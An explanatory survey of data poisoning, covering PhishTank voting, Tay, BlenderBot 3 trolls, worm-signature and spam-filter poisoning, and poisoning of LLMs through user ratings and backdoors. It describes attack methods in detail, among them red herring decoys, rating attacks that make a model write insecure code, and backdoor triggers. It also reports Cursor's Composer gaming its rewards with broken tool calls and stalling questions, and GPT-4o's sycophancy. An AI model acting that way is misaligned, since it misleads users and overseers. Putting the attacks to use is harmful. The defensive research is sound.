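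A few people cast most of the crowd's votes. The 25 moderators among the 3,798 participants cast 74% of the 881,511 votes. A few people voted over 100,000 times each, while most voted only a handful of times. Among users with at least 30 votes, participation followed a power law, with the share who cast more than x votes falling in proportion to x^−0.646. This means that about 23% of the users who cast more than a given number of votes cast more than ten times that number.

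Experienced contributors were more accurate. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses sent in by people who submitted only once, compared with 1.2% for the most active submitters. PhishTank didn't publish individual votes, so Moore and Clayton used disagreement as a rough measure of voting mistakes. People with fewer than 100 votes took part in a divided vote 14% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the most active voters.

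PhishTank's final decisions were mostly right, but Moore and Clayton found 42 that it later reversed, 39 of which had wrongly listed a site as phishing. Thirty of those sites were legitimate, including eBay's main address. The true number of reversals may be higher, because PhishTank overwrote old decisions and the researchers began checking for changes only after they noticed this. Voters had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases.

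Moore and Clayton also looked for signs of coordination. They found 161 users who cast most of their votes on disputed addresses, and these users voted on the same addresses nearly ninety times as often as expected by chance. The users could have been one person with many accounts, but the researchers thought it more likely that well-meaning people were making the same mistakes. The ninety-fold figure is also too high, because Moore and Clayton calculated the chance rate across all addresses, although these users by definition voted mostly on the 3% that were disputed. Allowing for that reduces the figure to roughly three to ten times.

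The study showed how easily an attacker could prepare to rig PhishTank's votes, though it documented no cases of vote-rigging. PhishTank gave more weight to users with accurate records. Since 97% of submissions really were phishing, anyone could build a good record by voting yes every time. Banning people whose submissions were wrong more than 5% of the time would have excluded 44% of submitters. Voting was also slow. PhishTank confirmed ordinary phishing addresses about 16 hours later than a company whose own employees checked them.

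### Was Tay poisoned?

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted racist messages and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised two days after the release in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is now a standard example of data poisoning. Its entry in MITRE ATLAS describes users flooding Tay with offensive language, which it learned and repeated unprompted to innocent people. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gives much the same account. Before the launch, a Microsoft researcher told BuzzFeed News that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

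Both accounts also mention a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, and a program can repeat text without learning from it. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan posts. Users had baited Tay for almost six hours before one of them stumbled on the command, but the blogger did not consider that earlier baiting to be poisoning. Five minutes after the discovery, someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger first called the use of the command poisoning, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence that Tay later reused the inserted text.

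Some of Tay's offensive replies, including a denial of the Holocaust, didn't involve the command. They could have come from that day's conversations or from the text Microsoft had used to build the system. The blogger had no access to Tay's code and admitted that the analysis might be wrong. Still, the surviving tweets suggest that users caused much of the damage by exploiting the system without changing it, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

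A smaller case quoted on the same blog looks more like a real attack, though the account is one person's recollection on an internet forum. A developer's chatbot became casually racist a day or two after going live, and the developer used the logs to trace the change to one hostile user. Months later, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks.

### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta took a slower approach with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that they would train it on users' conversations in large batches rather than update it live. This gave Meta time to inspect the data before the model learned from it.

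*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to separate helpful users from trolls, its term for people who give careless or malicious feedback. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 examples, about ten from each simulated user. Half the users were trolls, a far higher poisoning rate than in most of the malware experiments.

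To filter the data, the researchers split it into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and used it to predict the labels. A filter could then discard individual examples where the user's label differed from the prediction, or everything from a user whose labels differed too often. The most successful filter removed all data from the worst users and only the suspicious examples from everyone else.

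The table shows the trained classifier's error rate on clean test data, averaged over safe and unsafe messages. "Gaslight" trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe.

| What the filter removes | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls label everything safe | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
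| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Exactly the trolls' bad data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped a lot against trolls who reversed labels, but all three filters made the gaslight attack worse. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, which left the model little basis for doubting the trolls. Spammers who report their own well-disguised spam as legitimate use a very similar tactic, so these results give little reason to expect the filters to stop the kind of attack Bursztein saw on Gmail.

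The team also tried a user-level method on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. It identified poor-quality messages better than a method that judged each message separately. But the experiment tested whether the method could spot rude or unhelpful people, and the users hadn't labelled the messages, so it couldn't show whether the method would catch dishonest raters.

Abusive chat and unreliable ratings turn out to be different problems. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations and classed 26% as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of their messages. Paid reviewers judged 46% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate to be good, and the figure was only slightly higher in adversarial conversations (50%) than in standard ones (44%). Xu and colleagues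 infer that many people who abused the chatbot still rated it sincerely.

They then trained a model to predict whether a reply was good. Trained on users' ratings alone, it was 80.7% accurate, and filtering out suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%. Training on paid reviewers' labels raised accuracy to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. Adding the filtered user ratings to the paid labels improved general accuracy slightly, to 89.2%, but accuracy at distinguishing safe and unsafe messages fell from 90.4% to 87.6%.

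The public's conversations were more useful than its ratings for improving the safety classifier. Xu and colleagues retrained the classifier on BlenderBot 3 conversations that paid reviewers had labelled. Its score on such conversations rose from 51 to 98, where 100 means no missed harm and no false alarms. The old score was low partly because the test included the failures that the original classifier had missed. After retraining, the classifier's score on an older set of deliberately difficult messages fell from 86 to 79.

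## Can a detector learn safely from samples its attackers supply?

When Meta's researchers replaced users' ratings of BlenderBot 3 with labels from paid reviewers, attackers could no longer choose the labels, but they could still write the messages being labelled. Between 2006 and 2008, security researchers studied worm detectors and spam filters that retrained automatically on captured attacks, to find out how much harm an attacker could do by controlling only the samples.

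### What every copy of a worm shares

A worm is a program that spreads between computers by exploiting a flaw in their software. A network can block a worm by checking incoming traffic for its signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies it, but in 2005 experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared. A worm could also rewrite most of its code for each new victim, so that its copies had no long stretch of bytes in common.

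*Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) described a system that automatically writes signatures for such worms. It relies on the fact that a worm must trigger a particular flaw. The request usually needs certain keywords to reach the faulty code, and then a value that diverts the program. The researchers surveyed more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all forced the attacker to keep some bytes fixed.

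A separate tool sorts traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool, for example by detecting which computers are scanning the network. In its simplest form, Polygraph lists every string of bytes found in all the suspicious samples and blocks any request that contains all of those strings. Some of the strings are only two or three bytes long and turn up in harmless traffic, but harmless requests rarely contain all of them. A stricter form also requires the strings to come in the right order. A third form, the Bayes signature, scores each string by how much more common it is in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous one, and blocks requests whose total score passes a threshold.

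### Correct labels, misleading samples

A year later, the same three researchers attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006). They assumed perfect labelling, so everything in the suspicious pool really was a worm. The attacker controlled only the parts of the worm that the exploit didn't need.

The attacker fills those parts with decoys, useless strings that every early copy carries. Polygraph can't distinguish them from the essential strings, so it adds them to the signature. The worm then leaves out one decoy and no longer matches. Once Polygraph captures a new copy and removes that decoy from the signature, the worm leaves out another. With 400 decoys, the signature misses every current copy until Polygraph has captured 400 samples.

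Newsome and colleagues called this a red herring attack. They modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with the learner watching 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. The worm picks addresses at random, so for each sample the learner receives, an unblocked worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable computers. Without decoys, the learner needs five samples, and the worm infects 4,990 computers (0.5%). With 400 decoys, it infects 330,000 (33%). The model favours the defender because it assumes that new signatures reach everyone instantly.

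A simpler version doesn't require the worm to react to new signatures. Each copy carries each of α decoys with probability p. After s samples, about αp^s decoys have appeared in every sample, so they are in the signature. A new copy escapes unless it carries all of them, so the false negative rate is 1 − p^(αp^s). With 400 decoys and p = 0.995, a signature built from 100 samples contains about 242 decoys and misses about 70% of new copies. The researchers built this version around a real web-server exploit, and the measured rates matched the formula.

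Polygraph's Bayes signatures resist these decoys because their threshold depends on harmless traffic, which doesn't contain the decoys. But the attacker can instead use strings that appear together in a small share of harmless requests, say 5%. If each copy of the worm carries only some of these strings, a harmless request with all of them can score higher than the worm. The learner must then either block those harmless requests or miss every worm, and collecting more samples doesn't help. Newsome and colleagues analyzed this attack mathematically but didn't run it against a live system. They suggested that spammers could similarly put the vocabulary of job offers in their spam, so that a filter trained on it would hide real offers.

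Correctly labeled data can still be unsafe to learn from, because a label marks a whole sample as a worm without showing which bytes make it one.

The design of the learner still matters. Hamsa, a rival system, stops adding strings to a signature once the signature causes few enough false positives. With the same 400 decoys and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. Newsome and colleagues thought it more promising to run the vulnerable program and trace which parts of a request caused the takeover. This analysis ignores decoys because they don't contribute to the takeover, but it requires running the vulnerable software at each monitoring point.

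### Fake worms and blocked visitors

Labelling is often poor in practice, and Polygraph's designers expected harmless traffic to get into the suspicious pool. They reported that the system still worked when harmless traffic made up 80% of the samples. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker designs that harmless traffic.

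The worm sends a fake alongside each real infection attempt. Both come from the same computer at about the same time, so many collection tools put both in the suspicious pool. Each fake shares some meaningless content with the infection attempt it accompanies but lacks the essential bytes. Polygraph groups similar samples before looking for common strings, so it tends to pair each real sample with its fake instead of with other real samples.

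Polygraph's code wasn't public, so the team wrote its own version and ran two series of tests, of 45 and 20 runs. With one fake per worm, or 50% noise, the attack defeated all three kinds of signature together in 44% of runs in the first series and 20% in the second. With two fakes per worm, those figures rose to 62% and 85%. The paper's claim that 50% noise defeats Polygraph most of the time is too strong for a system that uses all three kinds at once, though it holds for most of them used alone. Even so, Polygraph's tolerance of accidental errors was a poor guide to how well it handled deliberate ones.

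Accurate labelling would stop this attack, since the fakes don't take over anything. It wouldn't stop the decoys in *Paragraph*.

Both of those attacks hide a worm, but *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes one that makes a detector block legitimate traffic. The attack targets Autograph, which treats any computer that scans the network as suspicious and learns from what that computer sends next. The attacker's machines first scan the network, then send fragments of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph generates a signature from the fragments, and the network's defences then block legitimate requests for that page.

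Chung and Mok tested this attack on recorded traffic from two attacking machines, aimed at three pages of a university website. With fragments of a suitable length, one round of the attack was very likely to succeed at all the reasonable settings they considered. The resulting signatures mostly blocked visitors who used Internet Explorer, because other browsers send differently worded requests. Autograph also keeps a list of harmless content that it should never block. The attack still worked when the researchers put the target requests on this list in advance, because some fragments overlapped two listed items without matching either.

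One possible remedy is to test each new signature against a store of normal traffic, but Chung and Mok thought this would take too much memory and time. In a follow-up, Chung and Mok (2007) described two more advanced attacks that such a check can't stop when normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

### Poisoning a spam filter with spam

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, on messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails. They imagined an organization that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can send messages to the organization, but they are always correctly labeled as spam when the filter trains on them.

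The attacker fills these messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes scores each word separately. A word's initial score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose a word appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its initial score is 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages contain the word, that score rises to about 0.68. Once the scores of enough words have risen, the filter starts catching legitimate mail, and the user may switch it off.

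Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The most effective practical version of the attack used 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks.

The poisoning rate of 1% counts messages, but the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 of them contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. At that ratio, the 101 attack messages made up roughly three quarters of the text the filter learned from. A limit on message length would have made the attack much harder, although the researchers suggest attackers could adapt to such checks.

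The targeted variant tries to hide one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam that contains them. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, correctly guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though that was 12 emails out of only 20. This attack also needed a higher poisoning rate, almost 6%. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

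One of the two defences the team tested, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if including it causes too many errors on a sample of known mail. It caught every dictionary-style attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but the margin wasn't large. Each attack message reduced the small filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst ordinary spam reduced them by 4.4. The defence failed against the targeted attack because that attack affects a future message that the known sample doesn't represent.

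The other defence resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training, on the theory that poison raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but labelled almost all spam "unsure", even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The paper calls both defences successful, but that overstates the value of this one, which would save users little work.

Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out attackers who can get their messages labelled legitimate, and noted that such attackers could do more. The spammers who marked their own mail "not spam" on Gmail were trying to get it labelled that way.

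### How many mistakes an attacker can force

A better learner might have defeated all of these attacks, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that any such learner is limited in how quickly it can find the right signature.

The analysis assumes that the true signature is a list of n strings, all of which an attack must contain. For each string, the attacker can create lookalikes so that the learner faces r equally plausible candidates. The learner classifies one sample at a time and updates after seeing the label, which is always correct. It can use any method, but the attacker knows which one it uses.

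Suppose there are two essential strings and four candidates for each, which makes 16 possible signatures. The attacker sends a sample containing two of the four candidates for the first string and all four for the second. Eight of the signatures would classify this sample as an attack, so whatever the learner answers, it is wrong under eight of them. Each further sample halves the remaining signatures in the same way, until one is left after four samples and the learner has made four mistakes. An attacker who can predict the learner's answers can work out in advance which true signature would make all four wrong, so nobody has to falsify a label.

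In general, an attacker can force any predictable learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. Randomizing the learner at best halves this bound. The existing Winnow algorithm comes fairly close, guaranteeing at most roughly n(log r + log n) mistakes.

The results are much worse for a learner that must avoid one kind of error completely:

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | 2 strings, 4 candidates each | 5 strings, 100 candidates each |
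|---|---|---|---|
| May make either error | n log₂ r | 4 | about 33 |
| Must never block harmless traffic | n(r − 1) missed attacks | 6 | 495 |
| Must never miss an attack | r^n − 1 false positives | 15 | about 10 billion |

A learner that must never block harmless traffic has to use a signature that requires every string common to all the attacks it has seen. In the red herring attack described in *Paragraph*, attackers plant decoy strings in their early samples and then drop them one at a time, so each missed attack may remove only one decoy from the signature. A learner that must never miss an attack has to block anything that matches any remaining candidate signature, and each false positive may rule out only one candidate.

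The limits are weaker if the essential strings rarely occur together in normal traffic and the learner only has to classify real attacks and normal traffic correctly. For example, if a signature has ten strings with 100 candidates each, and normal requests contain at most five of the ten, the minimum number of mistakes for learners that add up weighted features falls from about 66 to about 7. Good performance is then no longer provably impossible, though it isn't guaranteed.

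In this model, the learner eventually finds the true signature because that signature stays the same. Venkataraman and colleagues note in their slides that if the attacker could change it, the learner might never converge.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a related theoretical problem, in which a learner can decline to answer while an adversary inserts correctly labelled examples into a random stream. Earlier work showed that a learner that knows what the ordinary stream looks like can limit its errors to growing with the logarithm of the stream's length. The paper proves that without this knowledge, an adversary can make errors grow with the square root of the length, even for very simple rules. For a million examples, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. Actual error counts also depend on constants, but reliable knowledge of ordinary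 data clearly helps the defender a lot.

### From worms to AI safety classifiers

A company that labels reported jailbreaks itself faces much the same problem as the learner in *Paragraph*. Even if the labels are correct, outsiders can add features to the samples that mislead the classifier. In *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 attack on retrained jailbreak classifiers exploits this kind of weakness.

The worm research also shows why the overall poisoning rate can be misleading. In *Paragraph*, the attacker wrote every sample of the worm, no matter how much other data the learner had. Similarly, the inventor of a new kind of jailbreak could supply only 0.1% of a classifier's training data but every example of that jailbreak.

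The error rates for Polygraph and SpamBayes don't apply to modern classifiers. Polygraph's simplest signatures matched only when every listed string was present, so an attacker could evade them by leaving out one decoy. A modern classifier combines many features and would probably still recognise an attack with one of them missing. SpamBayes scored each word separately, so one message could shift the scores of tens of thousands of words. A language model that reads words in context should be harder to mislead with a word list, though it may learn other misleading patterns.

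The lower bound applies to any learning method, including neural networks, but only where an attacker can make decoys that the learner can't distinguish from the real thing. It's hard to say what n and r would be for a jailbreak, which needn't contain any particular string. Jailbreaks also change over time, so a developer can't count on the learner eventually converging as it does in the model.

The remedy that Newsome and colleagues favoured is also harder to apply to jailbreaks. An analyst can trace which bytes of a worm took over the program. A developer can delete parts of a jailbreak and see whether it still works, but a model's answers vary between attempts, and two different parts may each be enough to get past the safeguards.

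## Can one user's ratings change a model for everyone?

In the worm experiments, attackers wrote the samples and other people labeled them. A chatbot user who rates answers has roughly the opposite powers, because the user picks the label and the model writes the text. In 2025, researchers at MIT used simulated ratings to make a small model endorse false news and write insecure code, even though rating ought to be safer because users can only approve or disapprove of answers the model already gives.

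### Ratings that reach training

The flattering version of GPT-4o is the clearest public case of ratings changing a widely used model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see it was behaving badly. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

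OpenAI's two posts describe the role of ratings slightly differently. The earlier one describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of teaching models to follow the company's behaviour guidelines, while the later one presents the reward signal based on them as new in this update. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. The company didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the clicks, so it's unclear how much of the flattery the clicks caused.

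OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

No attacker was involved in this, and a great many sincere people were giving similar feedback. One hostile user wouldn't have so many others rating the same way.

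Rating a conversation can also make it available for training when it would otherwise be excluded. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if people who have opted out of training click thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic doesn't train on its business customers' conversations by default, but makes the same exception for feedback. An attacker can therefore submit a conversation for possible training by rating it, though neither company promises to use every rated conversation.

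Coding tools also learn from what programmers do with a suggestion. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained models on the interactions of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out. The data includes suggestions they accepted or modified and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained models on data from Microsoft employees and found that programmers accepted more of those models' suggestions in several languages.

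The code editor Cursor updates its models much more often. Its Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

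Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent, Composer, every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user interactions into rewards, then tests each new version before release. Composer learned to exploit weaknesses in this system without help from an attacker. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests to software tools, so Composer learned to make broken requests when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

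The post argues that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done won't put up with it. That's reasonable for honest users, but it doesn't apply to someone who accepts bad code on purpose. However, that person's feedback would be pooled with feedback from a very large number of other users, and Composer's rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches of data to make visible progress.

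### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Two teams at Meta have published more detail, and they disagree about how far to trust users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They used its predictions as a reward, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

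Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so the team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This makes each heart count about a hundred times as much as in an ordinary sample. If 100 hearts from an attacker all entered the training set, they would make up 0.01% of it but 0.1% of its positive examples. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they kept adversarial examples in the data and avoided heavy filtering, which might have introduced new biases.

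In a live trial, the version with a small weight on predicted hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Optimizing too hard for hearts also produced a model that kept saying affectionate goodbyes. The team still recommends using predicted hearts as one of the checks before a release, because the predictions correlated strongly (0.95) with changes in real reactions across ten earlier models. As with GPT-4o, the same reactions would then influence both training and the decision to release.

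The team behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger was more cautious, concluding in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. People tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and often skipped useful clarifying questions. One version won more than 70% of comparisons based on predicted reactions, but real users became less engaged. The team now uses these predictions only to help choose which answers to train on, and the main reward comes from the judgements of trained annotators.

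Nie and colleagues also filter conversations for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicate prompts, and cap each character at 3% of the conversations. They do this mainly to get clean, balanced data, but these steps would also hinder an attacker who sends hundreds of variations on one prompt.

### How a thumbs-up changes probabilities

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access. Each training example has a prompt, an answer and a rating, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, and the model generates the answer.

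Most of their experiments use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from separate ratings. It adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the examples:

1 − σ(f β [r(x, y) − z(x)])

The important term is r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. So r starts at zero and becomes positive if training has made the answer more likely. The point of comparison is z(x), which measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall from the original model's (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how much a given change counts. The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

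Before training, every example therefore contributes 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an answer that got a thumbs-up, while z stays close to zero, then r is log 2, or about 0.69, and the example's contribution falls to 0.483. For an answer that got a thumbs-down, the same doubling raises the contribution to 0.517. Training lowers the total, so it makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. No term in the formula depends on whether the answer is true or whether a normal person would send the prompt.

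The attacker needs a prompt that produces the false answer sometimes but not always, because an answer that never appears can't be rated and one that always appears can't become more likely. In a simplified model with two possible answers, let p be the chance of the false one. The attacker can reward it in a share p of conversations, and each reward has an effect proportional to 1 − p. The expected effect per conversation is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

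Hillel and colleagues also say that their attack works by choosing prompts for which r starts near zero. But r starts at zero for every prompt, so the attack is better explained by how much room the probability has to rise.

Getting a fairly even split wasn't difficult. With the researchers' prompts, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two smaller open models gave it 47% and 68%. At those rates, an attacker would need roughly 150 to 230 conversations to collect 100 false answers, which one person could manage.

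The prompts contained the false claim, so the model was largely repeating the attacker's text. The rule that users can't write the answers is therefore weaker protection than it sounds. Users of Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, also got it to repeat offensive text, apparently without affecting what it said later. When a model is trained on user ratings, however, a thumbs-up can send the repeated text into training.

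Approving an answer to a contrived prompt can affect people who ask ordinary questions. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the answers to both, so a change that makes a sentence more likely after one prompt tends to make it more likely after similar ones. The attacker can make the prompts more similar by including the question that other people are expected to ask. In the experiment on invented animals, including the question raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim from 51% to 65%. That fits the explanation, though Hillel and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

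### What the ratings changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked their results on a second model of about the same size. They usually trained on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They used a public dataset in place of ordinary users' feedback.

The ratings were simulated too. A program assembled the prompts, answers and labels from prepared files, so nobody sent false ratings through a real product. A user could plausibly have obtained similar examples, based on the separate test of how often models give the false answer.

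The table shows how often the trained model gave or chose the answer the attacker wanted. "DPO" is Direct Preference Optimization, another form of preference tuning.

| What the attacker promoted | Method | Poisoned examples | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 65% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| Invented facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
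| Fake financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73% (34% before) | – |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% (5% before) | 5% |

The most worrying result involved insecure code. The attacker promoted a setting that turns off the check that a website is genuine, which can let someone else intercept the data. After training that included only 200 poisoned examples, the model used this setting in 60% of its answers to open coding questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack worked well because the model could already write code with or without the check, so training only had to make the insecure version more likely.

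The multiple-choice results for invented animals are harder to interpret, because a model that picks at random between two answers will choose the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% could therefore mean that the model had lost confidence in the true answer without coming to believe the false one. The further rise to 65% is better evidence that it had learned something false, but it's only 15 percentage points above chance.

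When the researchers asked about the invented animals or the fake news without offering choices, the model mostly went back to its original answers. This was true for training sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% of them poisoned. The model gave poisoned answers to 16% of open questions only after a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. An attacker would need far more than one account to supply half of a real company's feedback.

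The limit on what users can write also made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model on false answers to ordinary questions, as an attacker with direct access to the training data could, it chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Training it to repeat false text in response to odd prompts worked much less well, at least for teaching a new fact.

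DPO learns from pairs of answers, y_w (preferred) and y_l (rejected), by minimising the average of −log σ(β[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]). This increases the gap between the two answers' scores instead of judging each answer separately. Hillel and colleagues call the attack's effects under DPO "comparable" to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 65%. The DPO experiment shows that some effect can survive a change of method, but not that the attack works well against any kind of preference tuning.

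The models' general ability hardly changed in most of the experiments. After the attack with invented animals, for example, the model still scored about 60% on a short test of general knowledge, close to its original score.

According to the paper's abstract, a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". The experiments support this for small models trained directly on a few thousand ratings. Commercial systems may differ in an important way. At Meta, for example, users' reactions train a separate model, which then scores new answers. For a false claim about an invented animal to spread through that system, the scoring model would have to learn to score the claim highly, and the chatbot would have to produce the claim on its own often enough for those scores to reinforce it. That seems unlikely for a claim the chatbot would almost never make. It's more plausible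 for insecure code, which models sometimes write anyway.

### Do honest ratings drown out bad ones?

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the success of poisoning depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In the fake news results, the model chose the false headline 81% of the time with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000. With 100 among 10,000 clean examples, it still did so 73% of the time, even though the poisoning rate had fallen from 10% to about 1%. Companies with millions of users therefore may not be able to rely on honest ratings to outweigh one person's false ones.

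Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this idea on a much larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in every size of model, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

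They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. In these tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. This held for both an open 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

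These attackers had more power than a user who rates answers, because they wrote both the requests and the model's replies. Souly and colleagues also didn't test preference tuning. Their results weaken the assumption that a dataset's large size protects it from poisoning, but they don't show how many false ratings an attacker would need.

Clean data probably does so little to weaken a backdoor because it almost never contains the attacker's chosen phrase, so it rarely contradicts what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation for ratings, which is that most honest feedback is about other subjects and so doesn't cancel the attacker's effect.

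This suggests that an attacker's influence depends on how many honest people rate answers on the same subject. Suppose one honest rating in 1,000 concerns the attacker's topic. A pool of 10,000 ratings would contain about 10 honest ones on that topic to counter the attacker's 100 ratings, and a pool of 10 million would contain about 10,000. If the topic is an animal that the attacker has invented, there would be none, however large the pool. One person should therefore have a much better chance of changing an obscure fact or a rare coding habit than of making a model generally more flattering, since nearly every honest rating bears on tone. How much each account may contribute would matter in both cases.

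The share of poisoned data does matter when the damage is general, so adding clean data helps. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a random part of small language models' training text and measured the models' perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately Cε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training. If a were 1.5, for example, cutting the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the increase in perplexity by a factor of about 32.

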